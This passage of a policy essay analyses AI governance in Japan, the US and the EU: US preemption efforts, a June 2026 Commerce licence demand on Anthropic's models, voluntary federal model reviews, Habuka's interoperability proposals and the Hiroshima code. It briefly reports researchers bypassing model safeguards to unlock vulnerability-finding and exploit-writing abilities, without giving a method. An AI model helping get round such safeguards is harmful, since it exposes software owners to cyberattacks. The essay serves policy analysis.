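The Trump administration has tried to replace the state laws with one national policy. Trump signed an executive order for this purpose in December 2025, and the Justice Department has since joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Colorado's law. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the administration needs a court or Congress to do it. In March 2026 it asked Congress to override many state AI laws. NYU Stern's *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump's AI Plan* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves states their authority over child protection,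 and that five of its seven parts call for new federal action on subjects such as AI-enabled fraud. In June, a bipartisan House draft proposed a three-year override, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

### The order and the letter of June 2026

The US restriction on other countries' access to the best American models came in a letter from the Commerce Department to one company, Anthropic, and has since lapsed. *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026), dated 16 June 2026, mistakenly says that Trump imposed a ban by executive order. The executive order of that month, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contains no such ban.

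| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which sets up voluntary government reviews of advanced models |
| 12 June | Commerce requires Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, for Mythos 5 only |
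| 30 June | Commerce ends the restrictions on both models |

The order directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help the government choose those partners. The order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or clearance of new models.

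Ten days later the Commerce Department demanded a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites press reports that researchers had bypassed the models' safeguards, gaining access to their full ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. The department's letter also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, and turned the models off for everyone.

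The letter's legal basis was doubtful. Commerce relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but applied the restriction to every foreign person. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009 to 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and a bill in Congress that would give Commerce the power it claimed to have already. A customer with employees in Canada sued. Commerce then withdrew the directive, as Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) records, but the withdrawal didn't settle whether the government could do the same again.

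The episode gives some support to Habuka's view that the United States sees AI as a strategic asset. The danger that prompted the letter was real, but officials made no initial exception for Japan or any other ally. Kirton expected the executives at Evian to tell Trump that American cybersecurity, and success against China, depended on help from "trusted G7 friends". The "trusted partners" in the American documents, by contrast, are organisations chosen for early access. Anthropic described the first ones approved for Mythos 5 as US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that nobody outside the process could yet tell whether companies may share models with foreign governments.

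### Whether "market-led" still fits

Nobody outside the administration could tell because it hadn't published the framework for voluntary reviews, which an official had described as final in August. The reviews had already affected releases. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch.

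Conner calls this a de facto licensing system. He is a critic of the administration, but OpenAI's own statements support much of his account. However, the company agreed to the request, and the delay was short. A White House official also denied that the government approves releases, according to a CNBC report republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The denial may be legally correct, but OpenAI had just seen Commerce act against a competitor and had good reason not to treat the request as purely voluntary.

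"Market-led" therefore still fairly describes federal policy on most AI, including software that ranks job applicants. It no longer fits policy on the most capable models. Companies decide what to build, but since June 2026 the government has influenced when they release those models and to whom. Axios's *AI+ Government* called the result a "shadow AI policy", made case by case without clear rules.

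The new US approach resembles Japanese soft law in that officials make requests and companies cooperate. But Habuka's version of soft law depends on guidance that everyone can read and that outsiders help to revise. A company can follow unpublished guidance only if officials explain it privately, and its competitors can't check whether they were given the same terms.

Congress could replace the requests with binding rules. A Senate draft described by Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, would override state AI laws, put a duty of care on AI companies, and let the government block unsafe models. That would go further than Japan's draft bill, which would punish companies for disobeying orders but, as reported so far, doesn't require approval before a release.

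## The Hiroshima code of conduct and rules that work across borders

If the Diet and Congress pass the bills now in draft, developers of advanced models may soon have to meet safety rules in Japan, the European Union and the United States at once. Habuka has argued since 2023 that governments can spare companies much of the repeated work without adopting the same law. He calls this interoperability, which his 2023 CSIS paper defines as a mechanism that lets a certificate or process required in one country, such as a security certification or a privacy impact assessment, count in another.

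Identical laws would save companies even more trouble than compatible ones, but governments would first have to settle disagreements that Habuka thinks they can leave unresolved. He regards neither the European nor the Japanese approach as more correct, so in his October 2025 CSIS report he focuses on whether the two sets of rules can work together.

This goal is in tension with agile governance. Each time a government revises its rules, its partners have reason to check whether its certificates still cover what they used to. Countries that want to accept each other's certificates have to keep some rules fixed, or at least warn each other before changing them.

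### Three steps, from easy to hard

In 2023 Habuka listed three forms of cooperation in order of difficulty. The easiest is sharing AI incidents and good practice. He argued that rules should be based on harms that have occurred and remedies that have worked, rather than on abstract concepts. Policymakers therefore need, in his view, to learn from each other's cases.

Where good practice can be generalised, governments can turn it into international technical standards. Companies in hard-law countries would use these to work out what a vague legal duty requires, while courts and the public in soft-law countries would use them to judge companies' conduct. The most ambitious step is for countries to accept each other's certificates and impact assessments. In 2023, Habuka thought it was too early to discuss the details because most countries hadn't yet adopted their AI rules.

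The order is sensible, since a regulator can hardly accept a foreign certificate without knowing what the tester measured. But sharing incidents may be harder than Habuka suggests, because competitors, journalists and anyone thinking of suing a company can use its account of its failures against it. He later made a similar point when he warned Japan's government against criticising companies for what they voluntarily disclose.

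### Two obstacles he saw in June 2023

At their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, the G7 leaders agreed that AI rules should be "risk-based". In CSIS's *The Path to Trustworthy AI*, published the next month, Habuka warned that the term covers two different procedures. Under the EU AI Act, legislators sort systems into fixed categories in advance, by their purpose and users. Under the NIST framework, an organisation assesses each system by the likelihood and severity of the harm it could cause.

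The NIST method and EU law can lead to different risk ratings for the same product. A small firm that hires two people a year might reasonably rate its CV-ranking software as low risk under the NIST method, but EU legislators have already classified such software as high-risk. The firm could reuse its list of possible harms when complying with EU law, but not its low-risk rating. Habuka suspected that "risk-based" might have little shared meaning beyond the general principle that regulation should be necessary and proportionate.

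Habuka also warned that the G7 hadn't explained how technical standards, which give auditors in different countries a common basis for assessment, would connect to each country's regulation and liability law. For example, if a model causes damage even though its developer followed an international testing standard, a court in one country might treat compliance as proof of reasonable care while a court in another ignores it. He doubted that standards could settle everything, because fairness and explainability depend on discussion with the people affected as well as on measurement.

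### What the G7 agreed

The Hiroshima AI Process, which the leaders launched at the same summit, produced a framework by December 2023 with four parts: a background report by the OECD, 12 guiding principles for everyone who develops or uses advanced AI, a voluntary code of conduct for developers, and joint projects on matters such as labelling AI-generated content. Each of the code's 11 items expands one of the first 11 principles. The twelfth, on responsible use, is left out because the code is for developers.

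Habuka and David Socol de la Osa, a law professor at Hitotsubashi University, sort the code's contents into three groups in their 2024 CSIS report.

| Group | Items | What developers should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk management and governance | 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 11 | Test models before and after release, including by simulated attack; watch for misuse; publish risk policies; secure their systems; develop watermarks; protect personal data and intellectual property |
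| Stakeholder engagement | 3, 4 | Report publicly what models can and can't do; share information on risks and incidents |
| Ethical and social aims | 8, 9, 10 | Prioritise safety research; apply AI to problems such as climate change and health; help write technical standards |

The framework refers to "the most advanced AI systems", including foundation models and generative AI, without strictly defining "advanced". That wording won't go out of date, but it leaves each company to decide for itself whether the code applies to it.

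### How a voluntary code could become law

The 2024 report, which Microsoft funded, describes two ways the code could matter. First, companies might follow it voluntarily and write it into contracts, and courts might consult it when deciding whether a developer was careless. Second, governments might refer to it in their own rules or copy its content. If several governments did so, their rules would start to resemble each other without a negotiated common law.

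Habuka and Socol de la Osa identified ways each member could use the Hiroshima code in its planned AI rules. The EU AI Act calls for codes of practice, which could cite the Hiroshima code or include its content. Japan could use it to specify the duties that the ruling party had proposed for developers of large models. In the United States, it could inform the guidance that agencies were writing under President Biden's order, NIST's work on generative AI, or one of the many bills in Congress. Canada could incorporate it into its AI bill.

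Several of these routes soon closed. Between January and early February 2025, Canada's bill lapsed, President Trump revoked Biden's order, and the Japanese study group dropped the proposed duties. A plan that depends on adding a code to pending legislation is vulnerable to changes of government. The EU route stayed open because the EU had already passed its law.

The report also found that the code "lacks specificity to serve as useful material guidance". For example, a developer can agree to test its model thoroughly without learning which tests to run or what result should stop a release. Habuka and Socol de la Osa proposed a second version with the following additions:

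- **Definitions.** A glossary, and a method for deciding which systems count as advanced, perhaps by computing power, training data or the kinds of input and output they handle.
- **Formats.** A standard template for transparency reports and another for incidents, so that readers can compare companies.
- **Certification and audits.** Criteria for when a high-risk advanced system needs a certificate, with checks before it reaches the market and repeated audits afterwards.
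- **Redress.** Explanations and cheap, quick dispute resolution for people whom AI harms. The G7 could also discuss shifting the burden of proof from the victim.

These proposals are more demanding than the policy Habuka defends for Japan. Certification before sale is closer to the EU AI Act than to Japan's guidelines, and shifting the burden of proof would ease the difficulty of proving negligence that he described in Japanese law. He may see no contradiction, since the code would remain voluntary. But a detailed code with certificates and audits would lose some of the flexibility that made it easy for governments with different laws to sign.

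### One test report in three capitals

Suppose a developer tests a new model by asking it 200 times, in different ways, for help with a serious cyberattack. The model gives useful help six times, or 3 per cent. In December 2026, the developer offers the same report on its method and results to officials in Tokyo, Brussels and Washington.

| Capital | What officials can do with the report now | What acceptance would need |
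| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokyo | Read it as voluntary evidence; they can ask for more but can't punish a refusal | A legal duty that the report could satisfy, such as the one in the November 2026 bill |
| Brussels | Treat it as evidence that the developer has met the EU AI Act's binding duty to test the most capable general-purpose models | A rule on when tests done for a foreign authority are sufficient |
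| Washington | Read it during a voluntary review, alongside the government's own classified test | A federal rule that gives the report legal effect, and a way to compare it with a secret test |

The developer's report would be easiest to use in Japan, because Japanese law doesn't yet set a test for it to pass. Habuka suggests that Japan could use the Hiroshima reporting framework when it investigates advanced models, and this report would suit that purpose. EU regulators could also use the report but would judge for themselves whether the testing was adequate. The US review concentrates on what the government can find out about the model directly, so the report could inform that review but not replace any part of it.

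Before any of the three could rely on another's acceptance of the report, they would have to agree on which models need testing, how to run and score the tests, and who is competent to do so. They would also need a rule for updates, since a developer may change a model a week after the test. The report also covers only cyberattacks, so if another company builds the model into hiring software, the results don't show whether the software ranks women fairly.

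Even then, officials could agree on the figure of 3 per cent and disagree about what to do. One government might refuse anything above 1 per cent, while another might allow the release because the six answers contained nothing that a skilled attacker didn't already know. Governments can therefore accept another country's test results much more easily than its judgement of whether the risk is acceptable. Accepting only the results would still spare the developer two rounds of testing, and it fits Habuka's premise that countries may weigh the same risk differently. His definition covers both kinds of acceptance, but his case for the Hiroshima process would be clearer if he specified which one he expects.

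### Shared aims and compatible rules

In October 2025, Habuka identified four things that Japan, the United States and the EU have in common. All three treat AI as a top national priority and fund research and training. All three want government offices to use AI, partly to encourage others to do so. Each is developing scientific methods for evaluating risk: Japan through its AI Safety Institute, the United States mainly through NIST, and the EU through testing facilities and harmonised standards. Each also relies on partnerships between government, industry and universities.

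Most of this agreement is about industrial policy. All three governments want to lead in AI, but that shared aim may make them less willing to share information or accept a rival's certificates. Governments can partner with industry under almost any law, strict or loose.

Of the points the three jurisdictions have in common, evaluation science matters most for interoperability, because governments need comparable measurements before they can accept each other's assessments. But research programmes with the same purpose can produce different tests. Government use of AI could also help. Habuka expects the criteria governments apply when buying AI to become a reference for private services, so if Japan, the EU and the United States adopted similar criteria, companies would have a commercial reason to meet them.

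Kyoko Yoshinaga of Keio University takes a more patient view of the same strategy. In *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, Yoshinaga (2025) considers binding global rules unlikely and describes Japan's aim as "incremental convergence", in which countries gradually align through shared principles and learning from each other. On this view, common aims are a starting point, and it is too early to expect compatible rules. She also acknowledges that the Japanese model depends on trust and voluntary compliance, and that the government may need stronger measures if these fail. A year later, Japan's government outlined its bill with penalties.

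### Testing the claim of success

Habuka's October 2025 report describes the Hiroshima principles, the code and the later "monitoring process" as a successful example of interoperability. The process has done well as diplomacy. Governments with very different laws agreed on one text in about seven months. The Friends Group, a voluntary association of governments that support the process, grew from 49 countries and regions in May 2024 to 59 by November 2025, according to Japan's communications ministry. In February 2026, *Video Message from Prime Minister Takaichi for AI Impact Summit* (Takaichi, 2026) called for "an interoperable ecosystem", and its Japanese text put the group's membership at 60.

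But membership commits a government to very little. The monitoring process is a better test because it concerns what companies do. The OECD runs it through a long questionnaire, in which developers describe their safety incidents, their methods of finding and reducing risks, and their commitments to responsible conduct. Companies were submitting answers by June 2025, but it is unclear how many do so now. The communications ministry listed wider use of the framework as one of its two priorities for 2025, which suggests that officials weren't satisfied with the take-up.

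A high number of participating companies would be weaker evidence of good practice than it seems. In *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7*, da Mota, Hall and Osborne (2025) point out that nobody evaluates the companies' answers. A company can give false answers to the questionnaire, or accurately describe poor practice, and still appear under the Hiroshima brand, so the word "monitoring" overstates what the framework does. Da Mota and colleagues still consider it the best transparency scheme available, because no other had comparable support from states and companies, including the leading American developers. They recommend that governments make reporting compulsory, by law or as a condition of public contracts and funding, and that a council of outside experts and interested groups review the answers.

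Japan wrote the Hiroshima principles into its AI Guidelines for Business, which are voluntary. The 2024 report described opportunities for EU and American rules to cite the code, but in his 2025 report Habuka names no rule that does so. He also gives no example of a regulator accepting a Hiroshima report in place of its own paperwork. By his 2023 definition, then, the process has laid some of the groundwork for interoperability but hasn't achieved it.

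Habuka could reply to such doubts with his wider argument that every government's laws have trouble keeping up with AI. The EU's late technical standards support him. If even the most determined regulator lacks finished standards, it is unfair to expect a voluntary process to have produced mutual recognition in three years. This is a good reason for patience, but it doesn't make the process a success. Governments with the same problem can also respond in incompatible ways, as when the EU delayed binding duties while American officials made unpublished arrangements with individual companies.

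### Japan as a trusted link

Habuka hopes that Japan can become a "trusted nexus" in this fragmented system, a country that others trust to connect their rules because it doesn't try to export its own. A meeting that President Macron hosted on 9 November 2026 seemed to make that less likely. Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, reported that Prime Minister Takaichi called there for better regulation of AI but didn't sign the final document.

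The report appears to be wrong. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) had an early list of six signatory governments that did not include Japan, but a note under the list said the text was open to new endorsements. The next day, the Dutch government published a list of nine in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which added Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone. Japan probably joined after the first list was published, and some journalists kept using that list. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) still counted six countries on the evening of 10 November.

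Japan's signature fits its earlier diplomacy. According to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), Takaichi and Macron agreed in April to promote international governance in line with the Hiroshima process, and Macron backed her wish to host an AI summit in Japan. Jiji Press's *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026) reports that she raised the summit again at the November meeting. The host's version of the declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists the Hiroshima process first among the efforts that led to it.

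However, the governments that Japan would most need to connect were not among the signatories. Three EU member states signed, but the EU as a body did not. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part, but the United States did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. Despite its standing in Washington, Japan had also received no initial exception from the American limits on model access in June. So far Japan has been better at gathering countries that already favour cooperation than at linking the American and European systems.

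The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating advanced models, to publishing the non-sensitive results in a standard format, and to information sharing and early warning systems. They recognised the value of moving towards a common classification of incidents but didn't promise to adopt one. These commitments roughly match the first two of Habuka's three steps, and the standard format for results is close to what he and Socol de la Osa asked for in 2024. The wording on the third step is much more cautious. Companies must meet safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", so a government may recognise a foreign standard but doesn't have to.
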